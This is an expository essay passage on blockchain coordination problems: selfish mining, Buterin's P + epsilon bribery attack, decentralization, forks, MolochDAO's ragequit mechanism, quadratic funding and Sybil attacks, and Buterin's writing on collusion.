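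Miners can also profit from collusion with much less than half the mining power. *Bitcoin Is Broken* (2013), a post by two computer scientists on Hacking Distributed, described how. A pool that finds a block keeps it secret and starts work on the next one, while the other miners compete for a block that the pool can make worthless by publishing its own. Both sides waste some work, but the others waste proportionally more, so the pool's share of the rewards rises above its share of the power. This "selfish mining" is profitable for any pool with more than a third of the power. The threshold falls to a quarter if half of the other miners build on the pool's block whenever two rival blocks appear together. Some pools held more than a quarter in 2013, and pools had held more than a third before that.

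Buterin, then a writer for *Bitcoin Magazine*, argued that miners would not join such a scheme because they would want to protect the value of their own bitcoins and equipment. Hacking Distributed's *Altruism Among Capitalists?* (2013) replied that people still forge banknotes, although every counterfeiter undermines the currency he copies. Like the fish farmer who switches off his filter, a small miner keeps the whole gain and bears only a small part of the damage. Buterin's argument is stronger for a very large miner, who would bear much of the damage, but it fails against an attacker who wants the currency to collapse. A participant in a 2025 forum thread, *Qubic attack on Monero*, estimated that a sustained attack on Bitcoin would cost 10 billion dollars a year, which about forty governments could pay with less than a tenth of their revenue. Selfish mining had been part of the attack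 on Monero, another cryptocurrency, that August. The same participant thought Bitcoin could stop it if most miners agreed to reject blocks with inaccurate timestamps, a defence that itself requires miners to coordinate.

### A bribe that costs the briber nothing

In January 2015, Buterin published an argument, which he credited to the computer scientist Andrew Miller, that an outsider could get miners to act together even if they kept a promise never to collude. The argument concerns SchellingCoin, a scheme for telling a blockchain about the outside world, such as whether it rained in Paris yesterday. People vote on the answer, and everyone who sides with the majority earns a reward P. Each voter tells the truth because they expect the others to do so. This is a Nash equilibrium, but if everyone expected a particular lie, voting for that lie would be one too.

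In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) describes an attacker who makes a binding public promise to everyone who votes for his false answer. If that answer loses, he will pay them P plus a small extra amount, ε. If it wins, he pays nothing.

| | You vote for the truth | You vote for the lie, no bribe on offer | You vote for the lie, bribe on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most others vote for the truth** | P | 0 | P + ε |
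| **Most others vote for the lie** | 0 | P | P |

Let P be 10 dollars and ε be 1 dollar. If the others tell the truth, a voter gets 10 dollars for the truth and 11 for the lie. If the others lie, she gets nothing for the truth and 10 dollars for the lie. Lying is a dominant strategy because it pays better whatever the others do. Everyone therefore lies, the lie wins, and the attacker owes nothing. Even a voter who is sure the attack will fail has a reason to support it, because the attacker bears the risk of failure.

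With 101 voters, an attacker buying the vote outright would have to pay 11 dollars each to at least 51 people, or 561 dollars. The conditional promise would cost him nothing if it worked, and at most 550 dollars if it failed, when fifty people voted for the lie and lost. He would need to convince people that he would pay, but Ethereum, due to launch that summer, would make that easy because a smart contract could hold the money and release it automatically.

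The voters all earn their 10 dollars whether they tell the truth or lie. The losers are the people who relied on the answer, such as someone whose insurance contract pays out only if it rained. *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* introduced the idea to LessWrong and added a version for 99 players in which a successful attack also costs every player 1. A player who resists gets 10 if the attack fails and −1 if it succeeds, while one who goes along gets 11 if it fails and 9 if it succeeds. These payoffs have the same ranking as the prisoner's dilemma, so the attacker has created a dilemma among people who previously had no conflict of interest.

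Another LessWrong user objected that lying is not strictly dominant in that version. If 49 of the other players resist and 49 go along, the last player decides the result and gets 10 for resisting or 9 for going along. A split of 50 resisting and 49 going along is therefore an equilibrium, and the players collect more in total than they would without a bribe. Buterin replied that such a fine balance could not last among large numbers of confused and inconsistent people. He preferred to assume that a voter has no chance of deciding the outcome but that the attackers all collude, and he called this double standard a kind of principle of charity.

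His pessimism is reasonable for small stakes. Suppose a player is sure that the attack will fail unless her vote decides it. She gains 1 by going along if her vote does not matter and loses 1 if it does, so she would resist only if she had at least an even chance of casting the deciding vote. If she stood to lose 99 instead of 1, a chance of one in a hundred would be enough. Conditional bribes therefore work best on large numbers of small voters with little to lose, who would also find it hardest to form a cartel.

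Buterin considered several fixes. In one, voters in each round would decide who deserved a reward in the previous round, so an attacker would have to corrupt every future round as well. But if the attacker really paid for one distant round, voters would expect that round to go his way, and the expectation would spread back through all the earlier rounds. Paul Sztorc, who designed a similar voting system called Truthcoin, had a simpler idea, in which voters put down a large deposit and the losing side forfeits more of it the closer the vote is. If the deposit is 1,000 dollars, the attacker has to promise each voter more than 1,000 dollars instead of 11. The attack is still free if it succeeds, but few people could make that promise believable.

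The voters could also collect the attacker's bribes while the truth still won, which Buterin called counter-coordination. If sixty out of a hundred vote for the truth and forty for the lie, the truth wins, the sixty earn 10 dollars each, and the forty get 11 each from the attacker. The group earns 1,040 dollars, compared with 1,000 if everyone votes for the truth. But each of the sixty has an incentive to join the forty, and if enough of them switch, the lie wins. Buterin hoped that somebody would find a stable version, but he warned designers to plan for the possibility that nobody would.

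He then applied the argument to Bitcoin. At the time, a miner earned 25 bitcoins for a block on the version of the chain that won and nothing for one on the version that lost. An attacker who wants to reverse his own payments can promise miners 25.01 bitcoins for every block they add to his version, payable only if it loses. Miners then do better on his version whatever they expect the others to do. If the attacker cheats many merchants of small sums, resistance becomes a public good, and merchants tend to free-ride rather than organise it. Because Bitcoin miners put down no deposits, the attacker has to promise only about 150 bitcoins for a version six blocks long.

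Buterin concluded that proof of work has almost no margin of safety against such an attacker. He acknowledged that it had survived in practice, perhaps because enough miners were altruistic to make attackers doubt they would succeed. But he added that if designers may count on altruism, simple forms of proof of stake are safe too. He was replying to critics of proof of stake, but the argument is fair to both sides.

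### What a claim of security assumes

These attacks separate three assumptions that a loose statement such as "Bitcoin is secure" runs together.

| Assumption | Who can act together | What it implies for proof of work |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated majority | One attacker with a minority of the power; every other miner chooses alone | Secure if the attacker has less than a quarter |
| Coordinated choice | Any group of miners, including a majority | Insecure; a majority can rewrite recent history and keep the rewards |
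| Bribing attacker | Miners choose alone, but an outsider can make them conditional promises | Insecure if the attacker can credibly promise slightly more than the normal reward |

The uncoordinated majority model is a noncooperative game in Nash's sense, and the coordinated choice model is a coalitional game. The bribing attacker model falls between them. The people he bribes never talk to each other, but they end up acting as a cartel would because he has changed their individual payoffs.

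A blockchain's rules cannot forbid bribery. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Vitalik Buterin on Cryptoeconomics and Markets in Everything* (2018), Buterin told the economist Tyler Cowen that a protocol has no simple way to define a bribe and cannot detect a payment made outside it. A protocol also cannot jail anyone, so its harshest punishment is to take what a participant has already deposited.

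Buterin's preferred answer was to require large deposits. In his December 2016 essay *A Proof-of-Stake Design Philosophy*, he wrote that validators should risk penalties hundreds or thousands of times larger than their rewards. He wanted the system to hold up whether validators made their choices separately or together, with one layer of defence to discourage cartels from forming and another to stop them from doing harm. He thought that people's scruples and difficulty communicating would often make an attack harder than the formal penalties suggest. In his view, designers could not rely on this advantage but should not needlessly give it up.

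### Three senses of decentralization

People in the field usually called what prevents such cartels "decentralization", and they argued constantly about which projects had it. Buterin's *The Meaning of Decentralization*, published in February 2017, distinguished three kinds. Architectural decentralization is about how many computers make up a system and how many of them it can tolerate breaking down at once. Political decentralization is about how many people or organisations control those computers. Logical decentralization is about whether the system behaves like one object or a loose swarm. Buterin's test for it was whether both halves would keep working if the system were cut in two, users included.

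| | Architectural | Political | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional corporation | Centralized | Centralized | Centralized |
| English language | Decentralized | Decentralized | Decentralized |
| Content delivery network (one company's servers, holding copies of web pages near their readers) | Decentralized | Centralized | Decentralized |
| Blockchain | Decentralized | Decentralized | Centralized |

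A blockchain is logically centralized because everyone has to agree on a single record. Buterin thought this was often a good thing, but it means that people who disagree can't go their own way, as speakers of two dialects can. He admitted that many of his classifications were rough, and by 2018 he had changed one, telling Cowen that English was logically centralized because there is one language and people who depart from it have a harder time. *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, keeps only the political sense of decentralization, on the grounds that computer scientists already have better words for the others, such as "redundant". Collusion also concerns the political sense, since a thousand computers don't prevent it if they all have the same owner.

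Buterin then gave three reasons for wanting decentralization. One is fault tolerance. Five out of ten computers are less likely to all fail at once than a single computer is to fail, provided the failures are independent. But failures can share a cause. Four jet engines from the same factory may all have a fault introduced by one rogue employee, and if all the computers in a blockchain run the same program, one bug can make them all fail at once.

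Another reason is resistance to attack. An attacker may be able to frighten one person into giving up 50 million dollars, but ten people with 5 million each would have to be frightened at the same moment. A simple economic model that leaves out such threats shows no benefit from decentralization, because an attack that destroys 50 million dollars of deposits does the same damage whether one company or a hundred put the money up. Buterin added that big targets are cheaper to destroy for their size. Destroying a 10 million dollar building might cost 100,000 dollars, or 1% of its value, while destroying a 1 million dollar building might cost 30,000, or 3%.

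Collusion resistance, the remaining reason, is the hardest to define. Buterin suggested that the only valid definition of collusion might be "coordination that we don't like". Anyone can count computers or add up deposits, but an agreement between miners leaves no trace in the record, and the same agreement can be welcome or harmful depending on its purpose. He compared the problem to antitrust law and to the rule in some chess tournaments that stops two players from playing each other repeatedly to raise one player's score.

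Proofs that a blockchain is safe often assume what Buterin called the uncoordinated choice model, in which many small participants decide independently. Beside his discussion of this model, he put a photograph of a conference panel of Bitcoin miners and asked whether the model could be realistic when 90% of the network's mining power was organised enough to turn up together at one conference. The photograph shows that the miners knew each other and could have made an agreement, though sharing a stage is not collusion and many of the people on such panels run pools whose members can leave. In his conversation with Cowen, Buterin said that Jihan Wu controlled two pools with 42% of Bitcoin's mining power between them and owned much of the hardware. He said Bitcoin's users trusted Wu and another pool operator, Wang Chun, every day not to team up.

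### Coordination problems as a defence

If a handful of miners can reach an agreement, users need some protection that does not depend on the miners' restraint. Part of that protection comes from how a blockchain changes its rules. A soft fork narrows the rules, so some previously valid transactions become invalid, while a hard fork allows things the old rules forbade. Buterin's *Hard Forks, Soft Forks, Defaults and Coercion* (2017) explains that the two differ in who has to agree. Miners can impose a soft fork by themselves because users' old software still accepts every block they make. A hard fork needs the users' consent because their old software rejects the new blocks until they choose to upgrade.

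Ethereum's community debated both kinds of fork in the summer of 2016. A hacker was exploiting a flaw to withdraw money from The DAO, an investment fund that had raised $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. Developers proposed a soft fork in which miners would refuse to process any transaction that moved the stolen funds. Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) treats such soft forks as a colluding cartel going back on an agreement with users. Hacking Distributed's researchers had pointed out that an attacker could flood miners with transactions that took work to check but paid no fee. Within hours miners began to withdraw their support, and the soft fork never took effect. Most of the community then adopted a hard fork that undid the theft.

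Sztorc had also predicted that miners would desert the soft fork if somebody offered them a bounty of a million ether. In IBTimes UK's *Soft fork vulnerability means a mining oligopoly cannot engage in censorship*, Buterin answered that taking the bounty was a coordination problem, since a pool that deserted alone would lose out. On his account, the difficulty of coordinating would have protected the miners' agreement. But his bribery argument from the year before suggests that a briber could have removed this risk by promising to cover the losses of any pool that deserted alone.

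In 2017, when Bitcoin's users were fighting over the maximum block size, Buterin devoted an essay to the idea, *Engineering Security Through Coordination Problems*. One faction, Core, held that miners should only order transactions and have no say over the size limit or any other rule. Its opponents, Unlimited, wanted miners to have a large part in governing Bitcoin because they had the largest financial interest in its success. Buterin saw that Core's position is strong because coordinating is difficult. Miners who want new rules have to persuade many scattered users to change their software at about the same time, and any user who changes early ends up on a chain that hardly anyone else uses.

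Suppose a chain is worth 10 to each user if everyone uses it, and proportionally less if only some do. Miners propose a rule that would enrich them but make the chain worth only 6. A user gains by switching only if she expects more than 62.5% of the others to switch, so if everyone stays put, nobody has a reason to move. The same defence also blocks improvements. If the new rule would make the chain worth 14, she still gains only if she expects more than about 42% of the others to switch, so again nobody moves first.

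Critics can fairly object, then, that a defence against bad changes also blocks good ones. The two thresholds do differ, so an improvement is easier to pass than an abuse, and its supporters can campaign openly. The difference may still be too small to help when a decision is urgent. *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork* describes an accident that split Bitcoin into two branches. The operator of one large pool, BTC Guild, ended the split by returning to the older software, which gave the old branch most of the mining power. Without him, each miner might have waited for the others to move. In this case, the concentration of mining power that many people feared helped the network recover.

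Buterin had faced the objection in *The Meaning of Decentralization*. People praised the Ethereum community for agreeing on a hard fork and carrying it out within six days to stop an attack. He asked how a community could keep that ability without also helping miners to coordinate against everyone else, and he considered three answers. The first was to build protocols that survive collusion, which he thought necessary but insufficient. The second was a middle level of coordination, enough for upgrades but too little for attacks. He doubted that anyone could engineer this, though Bitcoin had something like it by accident because most of its developers spoke English and most of its miners spoke Chinese. The third, which he discussed at greatest length, was to make good coordination easier and bad coordination harder, through clear norms about what the system must never do and through contact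 between developers, miners and users, so that none of them came to see itself as a class with interests to defend. He suggested that designers rely heavily on users, the one group certain to be fairly decentralized.

That answer relies heavily on the users, who are hard to bribe because there are so many of them, but slow to act for the same reason. The paper *Blockchain Economics* presents a more optimistic model. In it, users' reluctance to leave an established record-keeper lets the record-keeper take all the benefit, but a fork copies the old records and so competes on equal terms. If switching were that easy, users could leave a bad chain at will, but the difficulty of coordinating would do little to keep them from being drawn onto a worse one.

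Buterin came to think that Bitcoin had been too cautious. According to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin critiques Bitcoin’s block size war, calls for innovation*, he later said that the big-block side was right that bigger blocks were needed but bad at building them, and that their opponents were too rigid in refusing hard forks. Maxwell criticised Buterin for supporting "rescue hard forks". The Block's *Vitalik Buterin pushes for Ethereum to respond to 51% attacks* reports that Buterin has also asked for more research into an automated response to such attacks, so that less would depend on people organising themselves in an emergency.

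The arguments about bribery and decentralization appear to come from work on cryptocurrency. Neither *The P + epsilon Attack* nor *The Meaning of Decentralization* mentions a rationalist essay, and the four people Buterin thanks in the first, Miller, Sztorc, Zack Hess and Vlad Zamfir, all worked on cryptocurrencies. The story by Alexander that he cited in 2016 is about two agents who agree to pursue the average of their goals, and he did not mention *Meditations on Moloch* there. But he was answering comments on LessWrong six months after that essay appeared, so he may well have known it. The link to a general theory of coordination is easier to document, because Buterin listed both *The Meaning of Decentralization* and *Engineering Security Through Coordination Problems* at the top of *Coordination, Good and Bad* in 2020.

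## Ethereum projects built to defeat Moloch, 2018–2022

On 14 February 2019, at a conference in Denver, the developer Ameen Soleimani launched MolochDAO, a shared fund whose members vote on grants for software that all Ethereum users need. He had written its code with Arjun Bhuptani, Layne Haber, Rahul Sethuram and James Young. Its documentation, *Moloch*, opens with lines from Ginsberg's poem and says that Alexander's essay "served as inspiration".

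Soleimani ran SpankChain, an adult-entertainment company built on Ethereum, and he thought the network was improving too slowly. In early 2019 he told the podcast host Laura Shin about a report his company had commissioned on Ethereum 2.0, the upgrade that would replace proof of work with proof of stake. A few researchers were writing the design, but nobody was managing the engineers who had to build it. Money was also short. Unlike some blockchains, Ethereum did not pay its developers out of newly issued currency, so development relied on gifts from people who already held ether.

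Every company on Ethereum would benefit from the upgrade whether or not it helped pay for it. MolochDAO's white paper described not contributing as rational, because the community gained more from such work than any single company did. The Block's *The never ending conversation* (2019), a column by a litigator, objected that investors care about their own return and need not mind if others gain more. The objection holds for a large enough investor. If 100,000 dollars of work would raise the value of all ether by 50 million dollars, someone who holds half a percent of the ether would gain 250,000 dollars and would pay for the work alone, while someone who holds a hundred-thousandth would gain 500 dollars and would not. But even the large holder would prefer that another large holder pay.

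The white paper also said that Ginsberg's Moloch stood for people's habit of choosing poor solutions to group problems. The litigator thought the poem had nothing to do with coordination. That is a reasonable complaint about the reading of Ginsberg, because the white paper credited him with an interpretation that Alexander had supplied. Soleimani joked about the name before the launch, writing "We must summon Moloch...to defeat Moloch," a line that Decrypt quoted.

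Twenty-two founding members put 100 ether each into MolochDAO, about 275,000 dollars in all. In May 2019 Buterin and Joseph Lubin, the founder of the Ethereum company ConsenSys, pledged 1,000 ether each. Lubin's announcement, which appears in CryptoGlobe's *Vitalik Buterin, Joseph Lubin Donate 1000 ETH Each to Support Ethereum's Development* (2019), credited another 2,000 ether to ConsenSys and the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports the network's development, but CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin, Joe Lubin Back $700K Donation to Ethereum Project MolochDAO* (2019) attributed it to individuals who worked there. With these contributions, the fund held more than a million dollars.

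### How the contract worked

Members held shares, which gave them votes and a claim on the treasury but could not be sold. To join, an applicant needed an existing member to submit a proposal and put down a deposit of 10 ether, which discouraged spam. The proposal stated how many shares the applicant wanted and how much ether, called tribute, they offered in return. The contract held the tribute until the vote ended. Someone who wanted a grant offered work instead of ether and asked for shares, which they could keep for the votes or exchange for ether.

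Voting lasted seven days. Each share counted as one vote, and a proposal passed if it had more votes for than against, however few members voted. In the seven-day grace period that followed, members who had voted no or had not voted could leave, or "ragequit", gamers' slang for storming out of a game. Members who had voted yes had to stay until the proposal was processed. After the grace period, anyone could have the contract process the proposal, for a reward of 0.1 ether. If the proposal had passed, the contract created the new shares and moved the tribute into the treasury. If it had failed, the tribute went back to the applicant.

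A member who ragequits destroys some or all of his shares and receives

treasury × shares destroyed ÷ total shares.

A member who holds 10 of the 100 shares in a fund of 1,000 ether leaves with 100 ether. The other members then own 90 shares in a fund of 900 ether, so each share is still worth 10 ether.

This rule limits what a majority can take from a minority, for example, when members with 60 of the 100 shares vote to give themselves 900 new ones.

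| | The majority's claim | The minority's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Before the vote | 600 ether | 400 ether |
| New shares created, nobody leaves | 960 ether | 40 ether |
| Minority ragequits in the grace period | 600 ether | 400 ether |

The majority gains nothing if the others leave in time, so it has little reason to try.

MolochDAO took its name and its diagnosis from Alexander, but its main safeguard, ragequit, came from cryptocurrency researchers who had criticized The DAO, the investment fund whose collapse led to Ethereum's hard fork in 2016. Soleimani had started work at ConsenSys in the week The DAO was attacked. He told Shin that MolochDAO followed two recommendations from Dino Mark, Vlad Zamfir and Emin Gün Sirer, who had wanted members to have time to leave after each vote and to be able to withdraw their money at once.

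Soleimani compared ragequitting to a hard fork, but ragequitting is much easier because a member can do it without coordinating with anyone. The ether a member takes out of MolochDAO is worth as much outside the fund as inside it, whereas a user who forks a blockchain alone ends up on a chain nobody else uses.

### What ragequit could not do

The contract gave members about two weeks to notice an abusive proposal and escape it. An attacker might also flood Ethereum with transactions to keep members' requests to leave from getting through in time. ConsenSys Diligence (2020), which audited the contracts, considered this very unlikely because it would be expensive and every member had needed another member's sponsorship to join.

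When a dissenter leaves, a grant costs the remaining members more. Suppose a fund has 100 shares and 1,000 ether, and its members give a programmer 10 new shares. Each of the 110 shares is then worth about 9.1 ether, so the programmer can cash in for about 91 ether, and a member with 10 shares has lost about 9. If another member with 10 shares ragequits before the new shares are issued, he takes out his full 100 ether, and each remaining member with 10 shares loses 10 instead of about 9. A mass exit could make this loss ruinous, so the contract cancelled a grant if the number of shares fell below a third of what it had been when members voted yes.

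The member who left can still use the programmer's work. Like Mike, the fish farmer who stayed out of the pact, he benefits without contributing, so ragequit brings back some of the free riding that MolochDAO was meant to cure. A member could also leave just before an expensive grant and apply to return afterwards. Soleimani said that nobody had tried this, but he expected the others to make a returning member pay more than he had avoided paying. He has also said that MolochDAO works because of its members' reputations among Ethereum developers. Artir, replying to Alexander on Nintil, thought norms of this kind would keep most traps in check.

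Letting members leave easily also limited the fund's size. Soleimani wanted Ethereum eventually to fund its own development with newly issued currency, but he told Shin that this version of MolochDAO could not manage such money. Any member could have left with a share of it.

### Quadratic funding

MolochDAO gave the most votes to whoever paid the most. Buterin and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl had published a different approach in *Liberal Radicalism* (2018), which grew out of Weyl's earlier work on voting. In their scheme, now usually called quadratic funding, people give what they like to the projects they like, and a separate pool of money tops up each project. If people give amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

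(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

The pool pays the difference between that figure and what the donors gave. The number of donors therefore matters a great deal.

| Who gives | Donors pay | Project receives | Pool pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person gives $10 | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| Two people give $5 each | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Ten people give $1 each | $10 | $100 | $90 |

The square roots lead selfish donors to fund a public good up to the point where economists would want spending to stop, when one more dollar of funding would be worth exactly a dollar to the donors as a group. If S is the sum of the square roots, the project receives S². A donor who has given c dollars and gives slightly more raises the project's funding by S/√c dollars for each dollar added. A selfish donor therefore keeps giving until another dollar of funding is worth only √c/S to him. Across all donors, these values add up to S/S,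 or 1.

In the example of the ten neighbours, a dollar in the common fund was worth thirty cents to each of them, so none of them had a reason to contribute. If all ten gave equal amounts under quadratic funding, an extra dollar from one of them would add ten dollars to the fund. Those ten dollars would be worth three dollars to him, so he would give the extra dollar.

Donors still have to fill the pool, and they face the usual free-rider problem. But a few rich donors can fund public goods without having to know which ones the public wants.

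The proof also assumes that each gift comes from a different person, acting alone. One person with 10 dollars and ten accounts can give 1 dollar from each, and the project will receive 100 dollars, just as if ten people had supported it. With a thousand accounts giving a cent each, it would receive 10,000 dollars. Splitting a gift equally among n accounts multiplies the project's funding by n. If the project is their own, the person recovers the 10 dollars and keeps the match. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities.

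A limited matching pool caps the total loss, but honest projects then bear it. Suppose fifty people each give $1 to a useful program, while a cheat gives $1 to his own project from each of a hundred accounts. Under the formula, the program qualifies for a match of $2,450 and the cheat for $9,900. If the pool holds only $1,000 and the organisers divide it in proportion, the cheat gets $802 and the program gets $198, instead of the full $1,000 it would have received without him.

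Splitting shares among false accounts gains nothing in MolochDAO, because 100 shares carry 100 votes whether one account holds them or ten do. A funding formula that counts people instead of money requires the organisers to know which accounts belong to real people. In 2021 MolochDAO gave Soleimani a grant to attack Proof of Humanity and BrightID, two systems that try to establish this. Ten friends can also exploit the formula by agreeing to donate to one another's projects, and identity checks won't catch them because they are all real people.

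### Gitcoin and the "Green Pill"

Gitcoin, a platform Kevin Owocki co-founded to pay programmers for open-source work, began running quadratic funding rounds in 2019. It became the main test of the formula and distributed tens of millions of dollars over the following years.

Some projects raised very little on Gitcoin. People from DAOhaus, which builds tools for funds modelled on MolochDAO, asked for 60,000 dollars to set up such a fund for a community worried about several global crises at once. Thirteen people gave 404 dollars, and the matching pools added 649. If all thirteen had given the same amount, the matching formula, applied in full, would have multiplied their total by thirteen, adding about 4,845 dollars. The gifts were probably unequal, and a fixed pool can rarely pay the full match. Still, the pools added about 1.60 dollars for each dollar donated, which is generous compared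 with ordinary matched giving.

The proposal also traces the slogan from Ginsberg to Alexander, and then to Owocki and Soleimani. It credits the last two with bringing Alexander's essay to DAOs in a conversation on Bankless, a newsletter and podcast about Ethereum. This overstates the conversation's importance, since MolochDAO's code had already credited Alexander in 2019. The proposal described the latest version of the Moloch software as "the One True Choice" for the community, and the people asking for the money had made the software.

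Owocki developed the theme in the podcast *Green Pill* and the book *GreenPilled* (2022). The name plays on the red pill in the film *The Matrix*, which shows whoever takes it the world as it really is. Owocki argued that programmable money could support a "regenerative" economy, one that pays people for doing things that benefit everyone, and he presented quadratic funding as one of its tools. He thus combined a formula from economists interested in voting and public goods with Alexander's story about Moloch.

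### From one Gardener to many small funds

By then the slogan had spread well beyond funding software. In *Ethereum: Slayer of Moloch*, published by Bankless in autumn 2020, David Hoffman gave Ethereum one goal above all others, "To slay Moloch." He retold the stories of the shock country and the fish farms, and recalled that the community had discussed Alexander's essay for weeks or months while prices were low in 2018 and 2019. He called Ethereum a factory for coordination mechanisms and suggested that coordination failures might explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations.

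Hoffman summed up Moloch as a rule that the better people coordinate, the stronger each person's incentive to defect. This does not fit Alexander's lake example, where an owner gains 299 dollars by switching off his filter whether or not the other farms pollute. Hoffman also left out the superintelligent Gardener at the end of Alexander's essay and Alexander's doubts about untraceable markets. His article appeared during a boom in new tokens and gave speculators a flattering account of what they were doing. He urged readers to tell newcomers the story of Moloch so that people who had come for the money would stay for the cause.

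Alexander wanted one authority above all competitors, whereas the Ethereum projects offered many small funds, each with its own rules, that people could join, leave or copy. Soleimani put "steal this code" at the top of the documentation because he expected other groups to make their own versions. MolochDAO's *Whitepaper Postscript* warned against "totalizing/totalitarian abstractions" and asked designers to build in redundancy, even if this made their systems somewhat less efficient. Artir had made a similar case for overlapping local institutions, but MolochDAO's documents don't suggest that its founders got the idea from him.

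The *Postscript* keeps part of Alexander's fear about machines. It describes how smart contracts could grow into an automated financial system and then into an artificial intelligence that turns the world into paper clips, and it calls this a real danger. It also acknowledges the paradox that MolochDAO must win the race in order to end it, and proposes to fund work in both directions.

This approach suits some problems much better than others. MolochDAO's members already wanted roughly the same things, and they were dividing up money, so a dissenter could leave with his share. A fish farmer who quits a pact to keep a lake clean can't take his share of the clean water with him, and he goes on polluting the lake for everyone else. Hoffman correctly described smart contracts as robots that can't defect, but they control only what people have deposited in them, so a polluter who deposits nothing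 has nothing to lose. Hoffman's examples included climate change and the Great Barrier Reef, where most of the people doing the damage would never have a reason to join. The funds could, however, make it safer for willing people to pay for something together.

HackerNoon's *The Invisible Enemy of Coordination Failure*, a sympathetic article from October 2022, conceded that the Moloch idea had never attracted much attention outside cryptocurrency circles on Twitter.

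### What the funds paid for, and who decided

In its annual report for 2021, MolochDAO (2022) put its grants since the launch at about 1.4 million dollars.

| Year | Grants | Average grant | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 31 | $8,800 | $273,000 |
| 2020 | 21 | $17,390 | $365,000 |
| 2021 | 15 | $49,615 | $744,000 |

The dollar figures are estimates, because members paid these grants in shares that a recipient could cash in at any time. The early money went mostly to Ethereum 2.0 and tools and services around Ethereum. Recipients in 2021 included the Ethereum Cat Herders, who manage the paperwork for proposed changes to Ethereum, and Flashbots, which studies how miners profit from choosing the order of transactions. Soleimani had said nobody wanted to pay alone for unglamorous shared goods like these.

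MolochDAO nearly lapsed. According to the annual report, it was "fairly dormant" in 2020 and many people assumed it was dead, although the rise in ether's price had brought its treasury to about 6 million dollars by September 2021. The fund had money and voting rules, but it had a free-rider problem of its own. Reading applications and reminding people to vote was tedious work that benefited every member, and few volunteered to do it. A contributor called Stellar Magnet revived the fund by getting a grant for a paid team, the ReallyBoringGuild, to run the programme. This took 7.6% of the 2021 grants budget.

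Low participation also affected who held power. *Accountability in Decentralized Networks*, an analysis of the fund's first six months, found 71 members in August 2019. Buterin and Lubin had 1,000 shares each, and 52 accounts had 100. Turnout never exceeded 30%. If both men opposed a proposal, it would take twenty-one members with 100 shares each to pass it, because a tied proposal fails. If turnout means the proportion of members who voted, about twenty-one people at most voted on any proposal. There is no sign that the two ever voted as a bloc to get their way. If they had, ragequit would have been little help, because it lets members withdraw their money but doesn't save a project that the largest holders have voted down.

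The litigator writing in The Block had made a similar point that September, arguing that companies have always given out votes in proportion to money. The litigator granted that the right to leave with one's capital was new, but said that an organisation whose money can be withdrawn at any time is hard to run. The column also warned that a group with no legal form might count as a partnership or an unincorporated association, so a court could make any single member pay all the group's debts. In 2023 a US federal court treated another DAO, Ooki DAO, as an unincorporated association in a default judgment for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

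Nathan Schneider argues in *Web3 Is the Opportunity We Have Had All Along* that a new technology makes people forget rules and institutions that already exist. ("Web3" is the industry's name for internet services built on blockchains.) Enthusiasts praised digital tokens for paying artists each time a work is resold, though European law had provided for such royalties since the 1920s. Credit unions, farmers' co-operatives and rural electricity co-operatives had long let people own and run things together. Co-operatives usually give each member one vote, without needing cryptography. Schneider names Owocki among the writers who imagine that the technology will make coordination almost effortless, and he thinks they overlook the investors who stand to capture it.

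He also sees some hope, since people who have forgotten the old rules may accept arrangements they would otherwise have refused. He cites Gitcoin, which gave some of its ownership tokens to its users in 2021, whereas American regulators had not let Uber and Airbnb give company stock to their contract workers. The co-operative movement had also noticed the new funds, and in May 2020 the Platform Cooperativism Resource Library (2020), a collection for people who want to run online services as co-operatives, added an essay on MolochDAO.

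Other groups reused the code, as Soleimani had hoped. MetaCartel was the first, using it to fund applications instead of infrastructure. The software index Ecosyste.ms counted 272 copies of the original repository by early 2024, though many may never have held any money. A contributor to DAOhaus wrote that hundreds of DAOs used the framework. Some later stopped using it. Protocol Guild, which shares donations among the people who maintain Ethereum's core software, now marks its Moloch contract as deprecated in its *Smart Contract Architecture*.

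MolochDAO also gave grants to Tornado Cash, according to Gitcoin's page on the fund. Tornado Cash hides the link between the sender and receiver of a payment. This gives users privacy on a blockchain where anyone can read every transaction, but it also helps thieves hide stolen money. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder hundreds of millions of dollars in stolen cryptocurrency. It lifted the sanctions in 2025.

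## The argument that coordination can do harm, 2019–2020

Seven weeks after MolochDAO launched, Buterin published *On Collusion*, an essay on what happens when tools that help people cooperate reach people who already cooperate too well. His *Coordination, Good and Bad*, published on 11 September 2020, left out most of the blockchain detail and applied the argument to wars, elections and markets.

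### Systems that cannot tell people from accounts

*On Collusion* starts with Bihu, a Chinese website that paid people for good posts. Readers who held its currency, KEY, could vote for a fixed number of articles a day, and each vote earned the author KEY roughly in proportion to how much the voter held. In Buterin's simplified version, a reader with n tokens and k votes a day earns an author n × q tokens per vote, where q is very small. A reader who spends all his votes on articles posted from his own spare accounts collects n × k × q tokens a day. With a million tokens, ten votes a day and a q of one millionth, he collects 10 tokens a day. Once everyone does this, the site just pays interest to people who hold its currency and no longer rewards good writing.

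Bihu seemed to have anticipated the trick, because it gave popular articles a more than proportional reward. But a very rich holder or a cartel could still make its own articles popular, and others could bribe readers to vote with them. Buterin admitted that bribery sounds far-fetched, but wrote that in practice it goes by friendlier names, such as a "staking pool" that "shares dividends", and that an exchange can vote with the coins its customers have deposited. An attacker can also borrow tokens, vote with them and give them back.

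A recent example came from EOS, a blockchain whose token holders elect the computers that produce its blocks. DSHR's Blog (2018) reported on a leaked spreadsheet, allegedly written by an employee of the cryptocurrency exchange Huobi, that listed deals in which block producers voted for one another and shared the proceeds. Leaks like this can reveal secret agreements, but nobody can prove that none exist. DSHR's Blog points out that the security of an open network therefore rests on an assumption that nobody can check.

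Buterin then made a general argument about systems that track accounts or coins but have no information about the people behind them. Suppose a blogger's posts benefit ten thousand readers, and each reader can press a button that sends the blogger a dollar. If pressing it costs the reader a dollar, it is an ordinary donation and most readers will free-ride. Pressing it therefore has to cost much less than a dollar, with the scheme paying the rest.

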